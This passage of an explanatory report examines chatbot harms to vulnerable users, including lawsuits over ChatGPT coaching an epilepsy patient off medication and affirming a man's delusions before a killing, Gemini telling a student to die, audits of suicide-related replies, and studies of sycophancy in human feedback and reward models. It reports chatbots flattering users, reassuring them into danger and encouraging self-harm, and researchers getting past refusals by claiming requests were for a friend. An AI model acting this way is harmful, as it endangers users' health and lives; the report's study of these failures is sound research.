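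The most detailed account is a New York Times investigation, which The Indian Express reprinted as *When ChatGPT’s medical advice led to tragedy*. The Times has its own copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but its reporters had access to Wan's chat history and quote it at length. Wan wrote at least some of her messages in Chinese, so some of the English quotations are translations.

ChatGPT had helped her get around a doctor before. In 2025 she wanted an unusually low dose of an antidepressant, and her neurologist told her it was unlikely to work. ChatGPT suggested that he could prescribe what he thought right and she could then take less "as you see fit". She asked about doing this without telling him, and ChatGPT said she absolutely could and that some doctors tacitly permit the practice. It gave the practice a technical-sounding name that several medical professionals told the reporters they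 had never heard.

In January 2026, Wan had job interviews coming up and was worried that her seizure medication was affecting her speech. She proposed a limited dose reduction, and ChatGPT called it reasonable. When she asked how much further and faster she could reduce the dose, it drew up new schedules. Within hours, it had gone from suggesting that she consult a physician to praising her for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription". Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told reporters that he would not have considered taking her off a medicine that was working.

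As the dose fell, Wan described confusion and a lapse of awareness that felt like her earlier seizures. ChatGPT explained the lapse as a "low-power mode" of the brain. The reporters counted at least 158 times that she expressed concern about the reduction. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional but often did not, according to Hindustan Times' *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*. When she wrote that she felt a little scared, it told her she had "absolutely no need to worry". Near the end she asked whether to take the medicine again, and it told her to stay off it.

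The medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes that the medical findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death.

ChatGPT complied with Wan's requests when it wrote the schedules. Its remarks about doctors mostly agreed with her, since she had told it that she did not trust hers. The reassurances are harder to classify. When Wan expressed doubts about the plan, ChatGPT defended it, whereas a chatbot that merely agreed with her latest message would have told her to stop.

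The model may have learned in training that people who are worried like to be comforted. Wan once asked whether a frightening episode was "not a major issue", which invites a soothing answer. Another possibility is that the model was staying consistent with its own earlier advice, as a system trained to continue text might do regardless of what it was rewarded for. The quoted messages fit both explanations.

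OpenAI called the death "incredibly heartbreaking". Rai's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* reports that the company said Wan had used GPT-4o, which was no longer available, and that newer models are better at identifying situations that need urgent attention. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after she is thought to have died. Her conversations took place more than three months after the company says it improved ChatGPT's default model, so the reported improvement did not make GPT-4o safe for her.

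The parents' lawyers also argue that OpenAI could have prevented such advice with a stricter rule. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for how its models should behave. Users cannot override the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. If the lawyers are right, OpenAI's policy left room for this kind of compliance, and the training method was not solely responsible.

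A ban on all medical advice would also block helpful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and that it can help them understand information and prepare for appointments. A narrower rule against planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed medicine would have covered Wan's case and still allowed most of those uses.

### Two other cases of medical advice

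Scott Winters, a former pastor who survived blood clots in both lungs, is also suing OpenAI. In Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, his lawyers allege that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months and steered him away from hospital. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) opens with a reply telling him that his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" was "buying [his] future".

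Like the replies to Wan, this one presents a dangerous course of action as progress. ChatGPT was probably agreeing with Winters, although the line alone doesn't show whether he already wanted to avoid hospital or ChatGPT persuaded him. OpenAI's answer in the Nelson and Wan cases, that the model is no longer available, would apply here too.

An older case involved no known flattery. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT advice ‘influenced’ man into psychosis, medical journal claims* describes a report in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* about a 60-year-old man who wanted to give up table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced it with a different salt, which slowly poisoned him. He arrived at hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate.

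His doctors could not see the conversation, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question. The reply included the same substance and stated that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The model simply complied with the request, although the same answer could be correct for a chemist and dangerous for a cook. A single question produced this failure, so it does not require a long relationship with the user or sycophancy.

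### Delusions that ended in a killing

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted several hours of YouTube videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT, so reporters could read many of the replies without relying on a lawyer's selection. But Soelberg chose what to show, and he had little reason to publish replies that doubted him.

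CBS News' *Open AI, Microsoft sued over ChatGPT's alleged role* reports that, in the videos, ChatGPT told him that he wasn't mentally ill and that he had been chosen for a divine purpose. ChatGPT also affirmed his beliefs that a printer at home was a surveillance device and that his mother and a friend had tried to poison him. The Wall Street Journal reported that he once asked it to look for hidden messages in a restaurant receipt. ChatGPT told him he had a good eye and found symbols that it connected with his mother and a demon.

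This is a clear example of a chatbot agreeing with a user, and with the receipt it also did what he asked. Soelberg requested a search that only made sense if his delusion was true, and by carrying it out the chatbot gave him new evidence for it.

The executor of Adams's estate, which sued OpenAI in December 2025, goes further, alleging that ChatGPT told Soelberg his mother was watching him and that delivery drivers, police officers and even friends were agents working against him. If the chatbot introduced any of these ideas, it did more than agree with him. Determining who raised each one would require the complete logs, which the estate says OpenAI has declined to provide.

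Soelberg's own estate is suing separately in federal court. Legal Newsline reports that he had struggled with alcohol abuse, and quotes the estate's complaint as describing a delusional world that he was "more than ready to believe". With that wording, the estate concedes that he was vulnerable before ChatGPT replied, which is compatible with the allegation that the replies made him worse.

The public chats contain no discussion of killing his mother or himself. A safeguard that screened only for talk of violence or suicide would have flagged nothing in them, because the danger came from his beliefs about a particular person.

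OpenAI did not address the merits of the estate's allegations. Its statement was similar to the one it gave in Shamblin's case, but the company also said it had begun routing sensitive conversations to safer models.

Chatbots have also answered people who were planning attacks on others. This is a different failure because the danger is to someone outside the conversation. The chatbot should refuse to help these users, whereas in the cases above it should have looked after the user.

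### A hostile reply to a homework question

In November 2024, Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's Gemini for coursework about the problems of older adults. Gemini gave ordinary answers until he pasted in a true-or-false question about children who live with their grandparents. It replied with a short tirade that addressed him as "human", called him a burden on society and told him to die.

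Google told CBS News that large language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. It said the reply had violated its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones.

The word "non-sensical" describes how poorly the reply fit the question but doesn't explain why Gemini produced it. The reply was fluent and kept to one theme, much like the speech of a hostile machine in science fiction. Nothing in the visible conversation asked for abuse, and the user had expressed no belief for Gemini to agree with.

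This case fits the approval explanation worst of those in this section. A reward model trained on people's choices should give such a reply a very low score. At most, the reward training failed to remove the model's existing ability to produce it. The Chai character Eliza had also been cruel, but to a man who was talking about his own death, while Reddy had been talking about his homework.

### Tessa, a chatbot built from scripts

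The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa at the end of May 2023 after an activist, Sharon Maxwell, published replies in which it gave her weight-loss advice. Much of it was standard diet advice, which can be harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. A psychologist who asked Tessa about weight loss got similar replies. Tessa was complying with requests, but given its purpose, its makers should have expected people with eating disorders to make them.

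Tessa was originally a rule-based chatbot that chose among replies people had written in advance. Unlike a language model, it could not compose new sentences, and it had no reward model. Researchers led by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft at Washington University in St. Louis had designed it to deliver a prevention programme and tested it in a trial with 700 women, whose concerns about weight and shape fell.

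The diet advice was not part of that programme. Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told NPR it had added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI in an upgrade the year before. The charity said nobody had told it about the change and that it would not have approved it. The advice probably came from the added feature. It isn't publicly known which model the feature used or whether that model's training included RLHF, so the episode is not a clear example of harm from a chatbot trained without RLHF.

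Tessa's original scripts are a better contrast. In a paper on the chatbot's development, researchers reported that Tessa sometimes gave encouraging replies to users who had just written something harsh about themselves, because the script expected a positive answer at that point. A reader who saw only the transcript might call this sycophancy, although nobody had trained the program to win approval.

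## How common are such replies?

OpenAI has published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress. Researchers have measured harmful replies to such users in many ways, mostly by sending chatbots artificial messages. There is very little data on how often harm follows these replies.

A million users may be in distress without receiving a million harmful replies. If testers ask only dangerous questions, a high failure rate is weak evidence of how often chatbots give harmful replies in ordinary use.

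### Users in distress

The main figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of emotional reliance, which it describes as an attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

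ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. From that figure, The Decoder calculated that each week about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning, 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million showed signs of emotional reliance. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding the three numbers would overstate the total.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The 0.15% figure for users counts only explicit signs.

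All these estimates depend on classifiers, programs that label conversations automatically, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method can change the results considerably. An invented example shows why. Suppose one user in 1,000 is planning suicide, and a classifier catches 90% of these users but also wrongly flags six in every 10,000 of the others. It will flag about 0.15% of all users, and 40% of those will be false alarms, because far more users aren't planning suicide than are. The classifier will also miss some users who are, especially if they write about it indirectly.

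The figures cover a single week, and different people go through a crisis in different weeks, so the number of people over a year is almost certainly higher than 1.2 million. The figures also don't separate distress that people bring to ChatGPT from distress that ChatGPT makes worse.

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer estimates of this kind. If the shares have stayed the same, every additional 100 million weekly users would include 150,000 people with signs of suicidal planning.

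### Harmful replies in real conversations

Reading a random sample of real conversations with people in distress would be the best way to measure how often chatbots reply harmfully, but outside researchers can't do this because the companies hold the conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, instead analysed 391,562 messages donated by 19 people who believed a chatbot had harmed them. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI.

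The team drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient", and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash apply them to every message. Two researchers then read the 81 messages that Gemini had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them.

After those 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings in 66.2% of cases. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The categories overlap, since one reply can both acknowledge a feeling and give a referral.

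The 9.9% amounts to about seven cases. With so few, the true rate for these users could be anywhere between about 5% and 20%, allowing only for chance. The real uncertainty is larger because several of the messages may come from the same person.

The rate is probably lower among ChatGPT users in general. The donors came forward because something had gone wrong, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The now-retired GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the chats, and GPT-5 for only 11.8%. Still, the logs contain real replies to real people, which very few of the other studies have. They show that ChatGPT also encouraged self-harm in conversations with users beyond the handful whose families went to court.

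The paper also counts 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts, but it gives two figures for the share of replies that encouraged violence. The share is a third in the summary and a chart, but 17% in the main text. The 17% may be a mistake, because the chart gives 16.7% as the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

Estimates depend heavily on the classifier. The 69 suicidal messages make up 0.018% of all messages in the logs, which is lower than OpenAI's estimate of 0.05% for ChatGPT as a whole, even though Moore and colleagues had collected logs from people in serious trouble. The most likely reason is that they set a high threshold and removed doubtful cases by hand, while OpenAI counted implicit signs too and accepted more false positives in order to miss fewer people.

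### What Anthropic found in a random sample

Anthropic sampled a million of its users' conversations on claude.ai from March and April 2026 for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), and picked out about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. A classifier, itself a Claude model, then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

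The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the sample, so they accounted for roughly 1,100 sycophantic conversations, about a third of the total. In many of these, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

Claude was also sycophantic more often when the user pushed back against it, in 18% of those conversations compared with 9% of the others. GPT-4o similarly agreed with Alice Carrier when she objected to crisis lines. The Anthropic figure suggests that chatbots give way like this fairly often in a different company's product, and in conversations where much less is at stake.

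Anthropic used these findings to build practice scenarios for training. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. The researchers measured this by giving the new models real conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic and grading how they continued. They say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models.

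The sample is far larger and less selective than the donated logs, but the behavior it measures is milder. Telling someone that their partner is definitely to blame is bad advice but seldom dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that its users are not representative of the population, that the classifier makes mistakes and that it can't tell from transcripts what people did next. In a separate study, Anthropic looked for conversations that left users less able to judge for themselves, which is closer to the harm at issue here.

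### Tests with single messages

Most other evidence comes from audits, in which researchers send prepared or simulated messages to a chatbot and grade the replies. An audit can test many models under identical conditions, but its failure rate applies only to the messages the researchers sent.

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues published a widely reported audit in 2025. They wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked clinicians to score each one by how likely an answer was to help someone act on suicidal thoughts (Euronews, 2025). For example, a question about which US state has the highest suicide rate carries little risk. According to 404 Media, the team put every question 100 times to each of GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024, producing 9,000 replies.

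The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports that ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk, and that all three models declined those with very high risk. The models were inconsistent on questions between these extremes. Claude tended to answer more directly than ChatGPT.

Direct answers can be treated as roughly equivalent to harmful ones only for the riskiest questions, though. Some of the 30 questions ask for advice about having suicidal thoughts, and a reply that urges the user to call a crisis line counts as direct. A reply that declines to help counts as indirect, even when it would leave the person worse off.

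RAND researchers repeated the test with newer models in March 2026. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent the same questions to GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They tested each model through its public website and through its application programming interface (API), which other companies use to build the model into their own products, and collected 30,000 replies in total.

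On the websites, 4.6% of replies to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 24.8% through the API. For high-risk questions, the next level down, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%. Companies can add instructions and filters to their own websites, and the difference suggests that these safeguards stop many answers the model would otherwise give. A person who talks to the same model inside a game or a small companion app may not have that protection.

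Many other audits use the API for convenience, so their failure rates may be higher than someone using ChatGPT itself would see. On the other hand, Cantor and colleagues switched off memory wherever they could and sent one message at a time, whereas Raine and Shamblin had months of stored personal conversations.

Audit results can also depend heavily on procedure. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a rerun of what appears to be the same 30-question test, in which Gemini 3 Flash answered directly 22% of the time. Cantor and colleagues got 71% from a preview version of that model through the API. No plausible difference between the model versions would explain such a gap, so the two teams probably graded the replies differently or used different settings. A percentage from one audit therefore deserves little trust until another team has reproduced it.

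Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), a group that included some of the same Stanford researchers, tested whether a language model could safely act as a therapist. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, they wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. They sent these to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models, sometimes after part of a real therapy transcript.

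The models responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time. Sixteen human therapists who took the same test responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the newer Llama models responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately to delusions only about 45% of the time. When one message came from a person convinced that he was dead, every model asked him to say more and none told him that he was alive.

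Five commercial therapy chatbots gave appropriate replies only about half the time, although the researchers had just ten replies from each. In the main test, the researchers gave the models written guidance based on clinical standards, which greatly improved their answers. Someone using the same models without that guidance would probably have received worse replies. The test's main weakness is that ten messages can't represent everything that people in distress write. The models are also old now.

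### Tests with simulated users

Tests that send a single message don't show how a chatbot replies as a conversation continues. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, set up ChatGPT accounts for three fictional 13-year-olds: a depressed girl with suicidal thoughts, one fixated on losing weight, and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. The group sent 20 prompts from each account in a conversation of up to two hours. It then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through the API.

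CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) reports that 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT replies were harmful; Education Week (2025) gives the number as 638. ChatGPT sometimes refused, but the researchers could easily get round this by saying the request was for a friend or a presentation. The Associated Press read more than three hours of the exchanges and reported that ChatGPT typically gave a warning but then provided detailed, personalised plans (republished by PBS, 2025).

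The 53% is the share of replies that were harmful when researchers wrote prompts about dangerous subjects and persisted after refusals, so it does not estimate a teenager's chance of getting a harmful reply. CCDH, which campaigns for tighter regulation, also graded the replies itself. The Associated Press read the chats, which gives some reassurance that the harmful replies were real but does not confirm the percentage.

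CCDH reports that 47% of the harmful replies contained follow-up suggestions, only some of which encouraged the user to go further. Press reports have overstated this finding. Education Week writes that 47% of the harmful replies led to a follow-up message encouraging further harmful behaviour.

Researchers have since automated this kind of test by having one language model play the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes 810 such conversations with nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated users combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. These combinations cover far more situations than a test with three invented teenagers. But the paper explains that the simulated user deliberately tries to draw out a violation, so the test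 is a better measure of how easily a chatbot fails than of how often it does.

Simulated conversations have another advantage over a fixed list of questions. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* points out that developers can train a model on a published list, after which a good score shows little about how the model handles anything else.

More recent models still fail some of these tests. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a rate of "high-intensity harm" of 8–12% for Claude and 10–23% for GPT-5.5 in conversations with simulated vulnerable users. When the simulated user was a suicidal teenage girl, both chatbots recognised the danger and asked about suicidal intent in their first reply. An audit that stopped after one message would have recorded only this good start.

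### What happens after a refusal?

The most informative recent audit examined what chatbots do after such a good start. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

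Every chatbot recommended outside help at first, and in 99.7% of conversations it did so in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending help after the user refused it. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94 refusals out of ten. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01, almost always dropping the recommendation after the first refusal. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

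Repeating a referral to help is not enough to make a chatbot safe. Claude models seldom repeated the referral, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies after the subject had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna did both well. Chatbots asked why the user didn't want help in just 2% of the replies that urged it.

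Nepal and colleagues also found that the chatbots that gave up sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support, as GPT-4o had with Carrier. The models in the audit were much newer than GPT-4o. The audit involved no long relationship, so a chatbot can take on this role within a few messages.

These replies are at most failures to redirect, and some may not be failures. Clinicians have no agreed standard for how often a chatbot should repeat a referral, and a user who hears the same hotline number ten times may leave. Nepal and colleagues used the API and worded the refusals identically in every conversation, whereas a real person might explain the refusal or change their mind.

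### Why do the rates differ so much?

| Source | What the rate counts | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues, chat logs | Encouraging or facilitating self-harm after a suicidal message | 9.9% | 19 self-selected users |
| Anthropic | Sycophancy in personal guidance | 9% | Mostly minor harm; company classifier |
| Cantor and colleagues | Direct answers to questions with very high risk | 4.6% on websites, 24.8% by API | Single messages |
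| Moore and colleagues, therapy test | Inappropriate replies to signs of mental illness | 20% or more | Ten messages, older models |
| CCDH | Harmful replies to risky requests | 53% | Determined requests; own grading |
| *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* | High-intensity harm | 8–12% for Claude, 10–23% for GPT-5.5 | Simulated users |

It would make no sense to average these studies' rates, because they have different denominators and count different kinds of reply. CCDH calculates its rate from requests designed to be dangerous, while Anthropic uses ordinary requests for advice, most of them about health, work, relationships or money. Cantor and colleagues and CCDH mostly measure practical assistance, whereas the therapy test gives the clearest results on validation of delusions.

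Almost all of them also use a language model as the grader, which may bias the grades in the chatbots' favour. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a separate experiment by McBain's group in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all rated possible replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the automatic grades with human ones. For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using the same questions as the automatic grader, although all six worked for one company, Spring Health.

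Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Some of the variation between studies must therefore come from real disagreement about what a good reply is.

### How often does harm follow?

None of these rates measures injury or death, since someone may ignore a harmful reply or come to harm after a good one. One of the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. This figure can't be used to estimate the risk to other users, because the researchers had looked for people who had been badly affected.

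Medical records are a less selective source. Moore and colleagues cite a review by Olsen and others of a large collection of psychiatrists' notes, which identified 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is probably an undercount, since chatbots appear in the notes only if the psychiatrist asks about them or the patient mentions them. The 38 could also include patients whose delusions merely featured a chatbot, as well as those whose delusions a chatbot made worse.

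Some people report that chatbots helped them. The therapy paper by Moore and colleagues cites a survey of American adults with diagnosed mental health conditions who use language models. Almost half had turned to one for mental health support, and more than half of those found it helpful, while 9% reported replies that were dismissive, wrong or offensive. The paper also cites a survey in which some users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped them not to act on suicidal thoughts. These reports have the same weakness as the lawsuits, because nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbot, but a fair estimate of harm would have to count them.

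A simple count of suicides among ChatGPT users would reveal very little about the chatbot's effect, because some users will die soon after a conversation even if every reply is excellent. About 49,000 people died by suicide in the United States in 2023, and over a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning.

### A small failure rate at ChatGPT's scale

Even so, it is possible to work out how many harmful conversations a given failure rate would produce:

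$$\text{harmful conversations per week} = N \times d \times f$$

Here $N$ is the number of weekly users, $d$ is the share who show signs of suicidal planning, and $f$ is the share of their conversations in which ChatGPT gives a harmful reply. OpenAI's figures give $N \times d$ = 800 million × 0.15% = 1.2 million people. For simplicity, we assume that each has one such conversation a week.

If ChatGPT handled 99.9% of these conversations safely ($f$ = 0.1%), 1,200 a week would still be harmful, or about 62,000 a year. At $f$ = 1%, the weekly number would be 12,000. If 40% of the flagged users were flagged by mistake, as in the invented example above, that number would fall to 7,200.

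The result also depends on whether a failure rate applies to conversations or to single replies. Suppose that each reply has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and that a conversation contains 50 replies. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

which would affect about 59,000 people a week. In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. Shamblin's last conversation contained many harmful replies in a row, and clustering of this kind means that fewer people are affected, but each of them more severely.

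OpenAI's own tests are not a sound source for $f$, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to make the model fail, and a reply can fall short of the company's guidelines without being harmful. The updated GPT-5 behaved as desired in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Using the 9% failure rate as $f$ would wrongly imply 108,000 bad conversations a week.

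Based on real use, OpenAI estimates that its updates led to a drop of about 65% in the rate of replies to users at risk of suicide or self-harm that fall short of its guidelines. It has not published the rate before or after the updates. If 1% of these conversations had been harmful and harmful replies also fell by 65%, the weekly number of harmful conversations would have dropped from 12,000 to 4,200. If the rate had been 0.1%, the number would have dropped from 1,200 to 420.

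## Do raters and reward models prefer replies that please to replies that protect?

The leading explanation for these replies is that the reward measures users' approval, which is only a proxy for what is good for them. The proxy works well for most requests. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula can see whether it runs, and approves of the answer if it does. But someone in despair may approve of a reply that agrees nothing will improve, and someone with a mistaken idea about a medicine may approve of a reply that confirms it because they don't know enough to spot the error. In both cases, any harm comes after the user has approved of the reply, so the reward doesn't reflect it.

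This explanation is right only if people prefer affirming replies to protective ones in at least some conversations, the reward model learns that preference, and optimisation makes affirming replies more common than they were in the starting model. Researchers have evidence on each step, but almost none of it comes from conversations about suicide.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a preference in the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and how closely the reply matched the user's views. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the crowdworker's choice from those features. It predicted 71.3% of choices correctly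 on pairs it had not seen, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

Whether a reply matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of whether a crowdworker chose it, though not always the best. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful replies also had an advantage.

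In a second experiment, the team wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher in 45% of cases. Similarly, crowdworkers chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing replies were unusually strong because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 drafts.

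The poor results for bare corrections may matter for conversations about suicide, because a hotline number with one sentence of sympathy is a little like a bare correction. If raters prefer a warm, attentive reply that also affirms the user's hopelessness, they may be rewarding the warmth and attention rather than the affirmation. In that case, they might prefer protective replies that were better written, without any change in what they value.

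The crowdworkers in that experiment did not hold the misconceptions themselves, whereas *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) studied advice about people's own behaviour. Across 11 models, the AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. In a mild example given by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was okay. The top-voted human answer on Reddit said that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

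The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. Even a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. Yet participants liked the sycophantic replies more. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), they rated the sycophantic model's answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person in the conflict, and that person's point of view, less often than the other model's did.

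This is the most direct evidence that people can approve of replies that don't benefit them, since the same replies earned better ratings and led to worse intentions. The pattern resembles ChatGPT's response when Zane Shamblin ignored a call from his father, which it called a "power move". But being unwilling to apologise is very different from suicide. Cheng and colleagues deliberately studied the general population, because earlier work had pointed to risks for people vulnerable to manipulation or delusion. Nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that affirms their despair, so evidence about them will have to come from logs and simulations.

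### How strong is the preference in training data?

A preference that appears in an experiment might still be weak in the comparisons that companies collect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta examined three public datasets of human choices. The first was the Anthropic collection from the 2023 study. The second came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers to their own questions. The third was Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries compared four replies at a time.

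The team's main criticism of earlier work is that it overlooks how often agreement is correct. A user who says something true or describes a real grievance deserves a reply that agrees. The researchers therefore had a language model judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's verdict on whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the human verdict in about 92% of test cases.

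| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

On average, people only slightly preferred the more agreeable reply, and much of that preference came from conversations in which agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally like flattery. Meta trains chatbots on preference data and so has an interest in that conclusion, but its result for the Anthropic data is consistent with the modest effect that Anthropic's own researchers had found.

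Behind the averages, the preference for agreeable replies varies widely between datasets. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal conflict, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The difference was 3.4 points in the Anthropic data and slightly negative in Community Alignment. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in the Anthropic data. The preference that training picks up therefore seems to depend heavily on who does the rating and what the developer asks of them.

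The preference for agreement was stronger when the user had signalled that disagreement was unwelcome, a smaller finding that is more relevant to users in danger. Alice Carrier did something similar when she dismissed crisis lines, as did the simulated users in the study by Nepal and colleagues, who refused every suggestion of help.

The other concerns unsupported claims that people make about themselves, probably the closest category to "I'm a burden to everyone". Community Alignment's annotators favoured replies that agreed less with such claims, by 7.7 points. The samples from the other two datasets contained too few examples to calculate a figure. A reward model trained on data with so few examples has to score replies to self-hatred largely from what it learned on other subjects.

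### Do reward models learn it?

Anthropic has also compared users' ratings of real conversations with the scores of one of its own reward models. In *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers and two outside collaborators looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that the conversation could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Even the most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the claude.ai conversations they analysed.

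The team also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Approval stayed high when the transcript indicated that the user had adopted a false belief, but fell well below average when the user had acted on the chatbot's words, often because the user already regretted doing so.

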